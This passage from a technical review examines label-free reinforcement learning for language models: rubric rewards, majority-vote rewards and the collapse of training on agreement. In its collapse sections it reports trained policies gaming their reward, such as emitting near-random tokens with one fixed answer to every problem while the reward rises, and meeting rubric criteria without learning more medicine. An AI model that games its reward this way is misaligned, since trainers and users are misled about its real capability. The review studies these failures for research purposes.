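The model-written rubrics worked about as well as the physicians' on two models and better on Gemma. The trained policies scored higher with one answer than the initial policies did with a synthesis of eight, although on Qwen the difference was within the error.

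In the last column, GPT-4o decided whether each answer was strictly equivalent to the synthesis. Training on these judgments made Llama worse than it was before training, probably because few long answers pass such a test and those that do may pass by accident. Rubrics give partial credit, so the policy can learn from answers that match only some of the reference.

GPT-4o graded both the training answers and the test, so the gains over the untrained policies may come partly from adapting to how it grades. The comparison between the two kinds of rubric is fairer because GPT-4o applied both.

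### Rubrics from better and worse answers

Wang and colleagues' method, SERPO, also trains on rubrics, but it derives them from differences between answers, without a pooled reference. Frozen copies of the initial policy write the rubrics and judge the answers.

One copy writes a few criteria for the question. The policy then produces eight answers, and another copy judges each answer against each criterion. As with a soft reward, the score is the probability the judge gives to a positive verdict. SERPO picks a good, a middling and a bad answer whose scores are as far apart as possible and adds them to an archive. Periodically, the first copy reads the archive and proposes new criteria that explain why the better answers are better.

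The weight of a criterion depends on how well it separates the archived answers:

$$d_m = 4\operatorname{Var}(z_m)\cdot\max\!\left(0,\frac{C_m-D_m}{P_m}\right)$$

Here $z_m$ is the score on criterion $m$. The criterion ranks answers in the expected order in $C_m$ of the $P_m$ comparisons between better and worse answers, and in the opposite order in $D_m$ of them. If every answer meets a criterion equally well, the variance of $z_m$ is zero and the criterion gets almost no weight. SERPO deletes a criterion that stays among the weakest for three rounds in a row.

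This is somewhat circular, because the earlier criteria determine which answers count as better. If the first rubric scores answers that call the tag an offer higher, later criteria gain weight by matching that ranking.

Wang and colleagues trained two Qwen models for 30 passes over the questions of HealthBench or ResearchQA, a collection of research questions from many fields. They then tested the models on the same questions. GPT-5.1, which had no part in the training, scored new answers with the official rubrics:

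| Training | Qwen3-4B, HealthBench | Qwen3-4B, ResearchQA | Qwen3.5-9B, HealthBench | Qwen3.5-9B, ResearchQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.3 | 57.3 | 44.7 | 68.6 |
| Vote on whole responses | 34.3 | 57.9 | 53.8 | 67.4 |
| Vote on claims | 43.7 | 69.4 | 60.9 | 79.5 |
| SERPO | 49.8 | 77.6 | 65.3 | 83.2 |
| Official rubrics with a 27B judge | 56.1 | 82.7 | 68.4 | 90.2 |

Voting on claims worked much better than voting on whole responses, though both used 16 rollouts per question. SERPO did even better with eight rollouts, and achieved roughly two thirds to nearly nine tenths of the gain from training on the official rubrics. The separate judge makes these results less circular than those of Jayalath and colleagues. But the models were tested on the same questions they were trained on, so the table does not show how well they answer new ones.

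### Agreement, truth and vague answers

Agreement is useful evidence of correctness when answers are short and wrong answers tend to differ from one another. Zhang and colleagues found that accuracy on mathematics problems rose during training as semantic entropy fell. Long answers can agree for reasons other than correctness, such as sharing a common structure, repeating standard advice or omitting the same things.

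Wang and colleagues also tested their HealthBench-trained models on MedQA, a multiple-choice medical exam that requires no judge. Voting on claims had raised the two models' HealthBench scores by 11 and 16 points, but it lowered their MedQA scores by about 0.2 points each. SERPO raised MedQA scores by only 0.9 and 1.5 points. The models had therefore learned to meet more of the rubric criteria, with little sign that they knew more medicine. Training on the official rubrics instead of agreement also changed MedQA scores very little, by −0.2 and +0.5 points.

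Some of the gain on long answers doesn't require agreement. When Jayalath and colleagues used a rubric written from the question alone, Llama's HealthBench score still rose from 29% to 34%, compared with 38% for rubrics written from the synthesis. SERPO raised Qwen3-4B to 43.5% without updating its initial rubric, almost the same score as with the vote on claims, though the responses became more than twice as long. A model can evidently describe in general terms what a good answer should contain, and training on that description alone brings much of the improvement.

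Rewarding agreement can also favour vague answers, because they have fewer ways to differ. Suppose a policy responds to the contract question 30% of the time with "It depends on the circumstances, so the customer should seek advice." The other 70% take a position and give reasons, divided equally among five meanings. EMPO would give the vague reply a reward of 0.30 and each specific answer 0.14. The advantages would be +1.53 and −0.65, so training would discourage the correct specific answer along with the wrong ones.

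The HealthBench results suggest that this did not happen with the vote on claims, since scores rose substantially on rubrics that check for specific content. Omissions are a more likely problem. Wang and colleagues point out that popular claims can still be incomplete when all the rollouts leave out the same thing. In medical advice, the missing information might be a warning about when a treatment is unsafe. The 4B model trained with this vote also dropped from 59.8% to 55.9% on LLMEval-Med, another test of medical answers, so its improvement did not carry over to different questions.

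SERPO gives almost no weight to a criterion that doesn't separate the answers. If all the answers to the contract question recommend seeking legal advice, a criterion that rewards this recommendation therefore has little effect. But the weighting also leaves shared errors uncorrected. If every answer wrongly calls the tag an offer, a criterion that checks for this mistake gets almost no weight either.

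## When training on agreement helps and when it collapses

A reference answer stays the same throughout training, but a majority vote changes with the policy. Each update makes the winning answer more frequent, so that answer is more likely to win the next vote. This feedback can raise accuracy for hundreds of steps, but it can also end in collapse, where the training reward keeps rising while accuracy falls.

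### How a vote sharpens the policy

He and colleagues start from the usual training objective, the expected reward minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\beta$. Suppose a vote has fixed the majority answer to one problem, and training continues with that answer until the objective reaches its maximum. The optimal policy multiplies the probability of every response with the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$ and then rescales all the probabilities so that they sum to 1. If the majority answer had a share $p$ before this full update, its new share is

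$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}, \qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad \frac{p'}{1-p'} = e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The fraction $p/(1-p)$ is the odds of the majority answer, so a full update multiplies the odds by $e^{1/\beta}$.

On the contract question, suppose 40% of rollouts wrongly call the price tag an offer, 30% correctly call it an invitation to treat, and 30% say something else. With $\beta = 1$, the first update multiplies the odds of the wrong answer, 0.40/0.60 = 0.67, by 2.72. The new odds of 1.81 correspond to a share of 0.64. Further votes and updates continue the process:

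| Full updates | Offer (wrong) | Invitation to treat (correct) | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The formula does not depend on which answer is correct, so if the first answer were the right one, the same three updates would raise accuracy from 40% to 93%.

The table assumes that each round measures the KL penalty from the current policy, as the derivation does. If the penalty were measured from the initial policy, the share would stay at 0.64 in every later round. That penalty offers little protection in practice, because trainers use much smaller coefficients than the table does. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) uses 0.001. Even a coefficient of 0.1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000, which raises a share of 0.40 to over 0.999 in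 a single full update.

### What the convergence proof supports

A real training step covers only part of the distance to the optimum. He and colleagues write it as $p_{k+1} = p_k + \eta_k\,(p^*_{k+1} - p_k)$, where $p^*_{k+1}$ is the majority answer's share after a full update and $\eta_k$ is the fraction of the distance covered. According to their theorem, if the majority answer never changes and its share rises at every step, the share converges to 1 geometrically with rate $e^{-1/\beta}$, meaning that the remaining share, $1-p$, shrinks by at least a constant factor each time.

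A rising share does not guarantee this. The sequence 0.40, 0.45, 0.475, 0.4875 and so on rises forever without passing 0.5. The proof in the paper's appendix relies on a stronger assumption, that $\eta_k$ never drops below some positive value $\eta_{\min}$. With $\alpha = e^{1/\beta}$, the remaining share then follows

$$1-p_{k+1} = (1-p_k)\left[1 - \eta_k\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_k}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_k}\right]$$

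The fraction in the brackets grows with $p_k$ and approaches $(\alpha-1)/\alpha$ only as the share approaches 1. The stated rate $e^{-1/\beta}$ therefore holds only for full updates, and only near the end. The proof also uses the limiting value as a bound for earlier steps, where the inequality runs the other way. Using the value at the starting share $p_0$ repairs the argument:

$$1-p_k \le (1-p_0)\left[1 - \eta_{\min}\,\frac{(\alpha-1)\,p_0}{1+(\alpha-1)\,p_0}\right]^k$$

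Convergence is still geometric, but slower than the rate in the theorem. With $\beta=1$ and a majority answer that starts with a share of 0.40, each full update removes at least 41% of the probability left on other answers, and close to 63% near the end. An update that goes only a tenth of the way removes 4% to 6%.

Measurements fit the slower version. He and colleagues trained a model on each of four problems separately, with 1,024 rollouts per vote. The majority answer never changed, and its share started between 7% and 15% and rose to about 99% in 50 steps. Over the last 30 steps, the combined share of all other answers shrank by an average of 8% to 12% per step.

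The theorem treats each problem in isolation. If it described a whole training run, every problem would settle on its first majority answer, and accuracy would end at that of the initial vote rather than fall towards zero. An explanation of collapse therefore has to include some link between the problems.

### Rising reward, falling accuracy

Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a majority-vote reward and measured its average accuracy on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC problems that were not in the training data. When they trained on the 12,000 problems of MATH or on 919 older AIME problems, accuracy reached about the same level as with the true answers. On DAPO, a collection of 17,398 harder competition problems, accuracy at first rose as fast as with the true answers. But it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell sharply, while training on the true answers kept improving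 the model. At 16 problems per step, the model had trained on only about half of the collection when accuracy peaked. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH, but only after more than two passes through the data.

The reward and the KL divergence from the initial model both jumped as accuracy fell. After the collapse, responses consisted of almost random tokens followed by the same final answer to nearly every problem. Shafayat and colleagues explain that the reward depends only on consistency, so a policy that ignores the question and always gives one answer gets the maximum reward. A policy that gives each problem its own majority answer gets the same reward.

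A model uses the same parameters for every problem, so learning to repeat an answer on one can affect its answers to others. Hwang and Hwang saw this in a small experiment in which a model answered each of 64 multiple-choice questions with a single letter. The model settled on the same letter for most of the questions.

He and colleagues found the same pattern with a different model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, trained on about 17,000 DAPO problems. At first, training on majority votes matched or exceeded training on the true answers. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while fewer of the individual rewards were correct and test accuracy fell. They then varied the sampling temperature, batch size per update, KL penalty and number of rollouts for five rewards based on votes or confidence. Performance eventually degraded in nearly every setting. A run that combined the most stable settings still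 collapsed at around 1,000 steps, after roughly four passes through the problems.

### The number of training problems

The outcome also depended on how many problems the policy trained on. He and colleagues drew subsets of 32 to 16,384 problems from DAPO and trained on each for 600 steps, with 32 problems per step. Runs on 32 or 128 problems stayed stable, and runs on 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the three smallest sizes with three random seeds, the runs on 32 problems never collapsed and those on 512 always did.

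They suggest that a policy trained on a few problems memorises its answers to them through local changes and keeps its general behaviour. As evidence, they report that the KL divergence from the initial model was only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 problems, and about twice that on 512. A simpler explanation is that a small set runs out of training signal. Agreement on the 32 problems soon became almost complete, and once all rollouts for a problem agree, the policy learns nothing more from it. A larger set keeps supplying problems on which the rollouts still differ.

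He et al. conclude that voting is safe for test-time training, where the policy adapts to a small set of target problems. Training on the 40 problems of AMC 2023 raised accuracy without a later fall, and AIME 2024 scores also rose.

Other results show that size is not the only factor. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, ran TTRL, the majority-vote method of Zuo and colleagues, with five instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks. These are the accuracies before training and at the end, in per cent, for three of the benchmarks:

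| Model | AIME 2025 (30 problems) | MATH-500 (500 problems) | MMLU-Pro mathematics (1,351 problems) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.8 → collapse | 50.7 → 62.3 | 39.5 → 10.9 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 2.4 → 3.3 | 63.5 → 70.9 | 53.6 → 46.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6.1 → 17.4 | 74.0 → 79.5 | 72.4 → 76.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 8.0 → 15.2 | 73.2 → 77.9 | 55.2 → 65.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.3 → collapse | 40.3 → 57.4 | 43.5 → collapse |

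All five models improved when trained on MATH-500, even though it is about as large as the 512-problem subset that always led to collapse, and training lasted about as long (roughly 625 batches of 32 problems). Two models collapsed on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a set small enough to be safe according to He and colleagues. Both had started with accuracy below 1%, so nearly all their votes must have been wrong. How often the vote is right therefore seems to matter at least as much as the number of problems. DAPO is harder than MATH-500, and a 1.7B base model probably produced many more wrong majorities on it.

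### Wrong votes that improved other problems

Wrong votes do not always hurt. In their first experiment, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, and rewarded confident responses. On 22 problems, training only strengthened the answer that greedy decoding already gave, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two wrong answers became right and one right answer became wrong.

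They then trained the model separately on six problems for which its most confident response was usually wrong. Training reinforced these mistakes, as expected. But on two other problems, which the model had not trained on, greedy decoding changed from a wrong answer to the correct one.

A larger experiment used 32 DAPO problems on which the initial vote among 64 samples was wrong and more than 40% of the samples gave that wrong answer. During training, the vote was right on one or two problems in the first steps and on none after step 100. Accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC still rose.

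The proposed explanation is that sharpening carries over to other problems and helps wherever the model already favors the correct answer. For example, suppose training squares each answer's share on every problem and rescales the shares to sum to 100%. If the correct answer starts with 45% and two wrong ones with 30% and 25%, accuracy rises to 57%. If the correct answer is instead the one with 30%, accuracy falls to 25%. The net effect depends on how many problems of each kind the test contains, not on whether the votes in training were right.

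The two problems that changed are a favourable case because they are the same two that had become correct in the one-at-a-time experiment, where the most confident sample was usually right even though greedy decoding was not. They show that this transfer can happen but not how common it is. The gains on AIME 2024 and AMC are broader, but both tests are older than Qwen3, so remembered answers may have contributed. Better formatting is another possible source, as with the gains from random rewards. In Wu and colleagues' experiment on newly generated arithmetic, rewarding wrong majority answers did not reliably improve results.

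### Which models gain from voting

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained Qwen and Llama models with a majority-vote reward on 1,024 problems and tested them on different problems. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had extra training on mathematical text, made lasting gains, and it made them in both mathematics and science. The general-purpose Qwen2.5-3B gained on science at first but collapsed after 500 steps, as its answers converged on a single output. Self-certainty, which rewards confidence, led to collapse in every setting.

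Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did not benefit from voting in these tests, although Wang and colleagues raised the same model's MATH-500 score by 17 points. They trained it on the test questions, and improving on those is easier than improving on new ones.

Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference between models to whether the reasoning in a response supports its final answer, as judged by another language model. In mathematics, Llama's reasoning often didn't support its answer, even when the answer was right. To test this explanation, they fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 mathematics problems before reinforcement learning, using either full reasoning traces or only the final solutions. Before fine-tuning, they trained some versions on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text.

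After fine-tuning on the reasoning traces, the model improved with the majority-vote reward, and it improved most when it had also been trained on the extra mathematical text. Fine-tuning on final solutions alone was not enough, even with that text. A model therefore doesn't have to start out specialised in mathematics to gain from voting. But the researchers had kept only traces with correct final answers, so this preparation used labels even though the later training did not.

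He et al. saw a similar pattern. When they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on DAPO with voting, almost none of the rewards were correct by step 200. For a version of the model already fine-tuned on reasoning traces, more than 80% stayed correct throughout. They propose using the step at which reward accuracy falls below 1% to predict how much a model would gain from training on true answers. Across seven models, a later collapse was associated with a larger gain, and the test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than full training. The trainer must know the answers to the test problems, because their measure of reward accuracy compares the vote's rewards with the true ones, although they describe the test as needing no labels.

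### Systematic bias and sampling error

A vote can be wrong because the policy favours a wrong answer or because the sample happened to contain too few copies of its favourite. Wang and colleagues separate these causes for problems with two possible answers. Let $B$ be 1 if the policy's favourite answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. Let $V$ be the probability that a vote among $m$ rollouts picks the other answer instead of the favourite. The probability of a wrong vote is then

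$$U = B + (1-2B)\,V, \qquad V \le e^{-2m(\rho-1/2)^2}$$

where $\rho$ is the policy's probability of being correct. More rollouts make $V$ shrink exponentially but leave $B$ unchanged, so they help only if the favourite answer is right.

Without reference answers, a trainer cannot tell whether the model's most common answer is correct, since right and wrong answers can have the same level of agreement. Agreement can also grow while the most common answers stay wrong. When Qwen2.5-1.5B collapsed on AIME 2025, the average share of the most common answer approached 100%, but almost none of these answers were correct.

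Wang and colleagues therefore address only sampling error. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO, pairs a response that won the vote with one that lost, and trains the policy to prefer the winner. When agreement on a problem is low, it gives more weight to pairs in which the policy already prefers the winner, which makes the update more cautious. GRPO, by contrast, reinforces the winners most strongly when agreement is low.

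They report that the method matched or beat three others in 24 of 30 combinations of model and benchmark. In two of those 24, every method collapsed. The method's clearest advantage was on the mathematics part of MMLU-Pro, where Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 45.3% instead of falling to 10.9%. They measured accuracy at the end of training, not at each run's best point, which makes the result more convincing because a trainer without labels cannot identify that point.

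### When exploration keeps several answers alive

Hwang and Hwang ask when exploration can stop a policy from settling on one answer. Exploration here means any term in the reward or loss that keeps probability spread over several answers. They call a policy collapsed when one answer has nearly all the probability, even if accuracy has not fallen.

They first model a single problem with $n$ possible answers. The reward is the probability that another sample agrees, and an exploration term of strength $c$ pulls the policy towards equal probabilities. The outcome falls into three regimes:

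- If $c < 1/n$, only concentrated policies are stable.
- If $c > n/(4(n-1))$, only the policy with equal probabilities is stable.
- Between these boundaries, the starting point decides.

For ten answers, the boundaries are 0.10 and 0.28. When the exploration strength $c$ is between them, a policy with one leading answer and the others equally likely avoids concentration if the leader's share $M$ is below one half and $c > \frac{n}{n-1}M(1-M)$. The required strength rises from 0.18 at a share of 0.20 to 0.27 at a share of 0.40, so exploration works best before the policy has sharpened much. However, in this model the policy avoids concentration only by making all ten answers equally likely, which also erases what it had learned.

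A bonus for rare answers can be less drastic. Suppose an answer that appears $N$ times among $G$ rollouts earns an extra $-c\log(N/G)$. When $G-1$ rollouts agree and one differs, the vote gives each majority answer 1 more than the minority answer, and the bonus gives the minority answer $c\log(G-1)$ more than each majority answer. The minority answer earns more in total if $c > 1/\log(G-1)$, or $c > 0.514$ for groups of eight.

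It also matters whether the bonus is added before or after GRPO divides rewards by their standard deviation. In such a group the standard deviation is 0.33, so the division raises the majority's advantage from 1 to about 3. A bonus added after the division must therefore be about three times as strong to undo concentration, and needs a strength of 1.375 instead of 0.514 to prevent it from the start.

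To test this, Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 problems from MATH-500, chosen so that the leading answer was wrong on half of them. Without a bonus, the policy became concentrated on 66% to 79% of the problems counted. A bonus of 0.6 before the division reduced this to less than 2%, and the same bonus after it had almost no effect. The effect on accuracy was mixed (in per cent):

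| Policy | One sample | At least one of 32 samples correct | Best of 32, chosen by a separate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 35.4 | | 60.3 |
| Voting | 48.1 | 56.1 | 52.6 |
| Voting with the bonus | 36.5 | 71.0 | 56.9 |

Voting without the bonus raised the accuracy of single samples even though the policy became concentrated. Adding the bonus kept more correct answers among the samples but eliminated nearly all of that gain in accuracy. With a good model to choose among samples, the untrained policy was the best of the three.

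Hwang and Hwang also prove that, in their model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes the answers' ranking by probability. It can keep a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it cannot make that answer the most probable one.

### Rephrased questions, slower teachers and filters

Co-Reward adds a second vote on a rephrased version of the question. A response earns 1 for matching the majority answer to the original question and another 1 for matching the majority answer to the rephrased version. This should expose mistakes caused by the wording. The second vote would not help with the contract question if the policy has learned to treat a price tag as an offer, because the policy would make the same mistake under any wording.

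In Wang and colleagues' comparison, Co-Reward was no more stable than a plain vote, as each collapsed in three of the 30 combinations. Co-Reward did worse than the plain vote in 23 combinations and better in two, both on MMLU-Pro mathematics. Wang and colleagues have a competing method, so their comparison may not show Co-Reward at its best.

Another idea is to take the votes from a teacher, a copy of the policy that changes more slowly, so that the labels do not follow every shift in the policy. But steady labels are not sufficient, as an extreme case shows. He et al. took one vote on each of 1,024 problems, then made 1,024 updates with the same rollouts and labels. The reward reached its maximum, and accuracy on three competition tests fell to zero. Reusing old rollouts so often is unusually harsh, so a slowly changing teacher with fresh rollouts from the policy might do better.

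Filtering removes problems on which the vote is close. EMPO, for example, skips questions with very high semantic entropy. Filtering reduces sampling error but keeps confident mistakes, such as those on the 32 problems with more than 40% agreement on a wrong answer. A fixed threshold also becomes less selective as the policy sharpens, because agreement rises on wrong answers too.

As a further safeguard, PC-Dr.DPO stores the rollouts for a problem once they all agree. If a later vote favours a different answer, it trains on the stored responses instead. This raised Llama-3.2-3B's final accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%, but it also preserves the mistake when the stored answer is wrong.

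### Stopping early with a few labels

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping when accuracy on a small labelled set peaks. On DAPO, this would have kept about 75% of the final performance reached by training with true answers. A small set is enough to detect a collapse. With 100 problems, one answer per problem and an accuracy of 30%, the standard error is about 4.6 points, so a fall of 15 points stands out. Finding the exact peak takes more problems or more answers per problem.

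When there are no labels, a sudden rise in both the reward and the KL divergence is a useful warning of collapse. In the DAPO run, though, these signs appeared only when accuracy was already falling, so the trainer would have to return to an earlier checkpoint.

### Whether collapse is only delayed

He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that better settings only postpone it. Their experiments support a weaker claim, because nearly all settings degraded, but training on small sets stayed stable for as long as the runs lasted. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, two models trained with a plain vote on the 1,351 MMLU-Pro problems finished with higher accuracy after about 3,400 batches, more than three times as long as the most stable DAPO run, though they might still have collapsed later. The evidence for the rare-answer bonus covers only 200 steps of training on 128 problems,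 and He and colleagues saw no collapse with a set of that size even without a bonus.

The reward makes collapse possible but not inevitable. A policy that gives the same answer to every problem earns full reward under a plain vote, and because all its rollouts agree, nothing pushes it to change. Rephrasing the question does not help, because the policy would give the same answer to the new version. Filters and smaller updates may make collapse less likely, but they do not rule it out. A strong enough bonus for rare answers does rule it out, but it does not favour the correct answer.

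Labelled problems mixed into the training set would favour the correct answer. Suppose 10% of the problems have labels and the policy can solve half of those. A policy that gives each problem its own best answer can earn an average reward of 0.95, while one that always gives the same answer earns about 0.90. Unlabelled problems stop producing updates once their rollouts agree, but labelled ones keep producing them as long as some rollouts are correct and others are not. But a tenth may be too few. When Egashira and colleagues alternated a faulty checker with a perfect one, they needed the perfect checker at every second step to prevent collapse.
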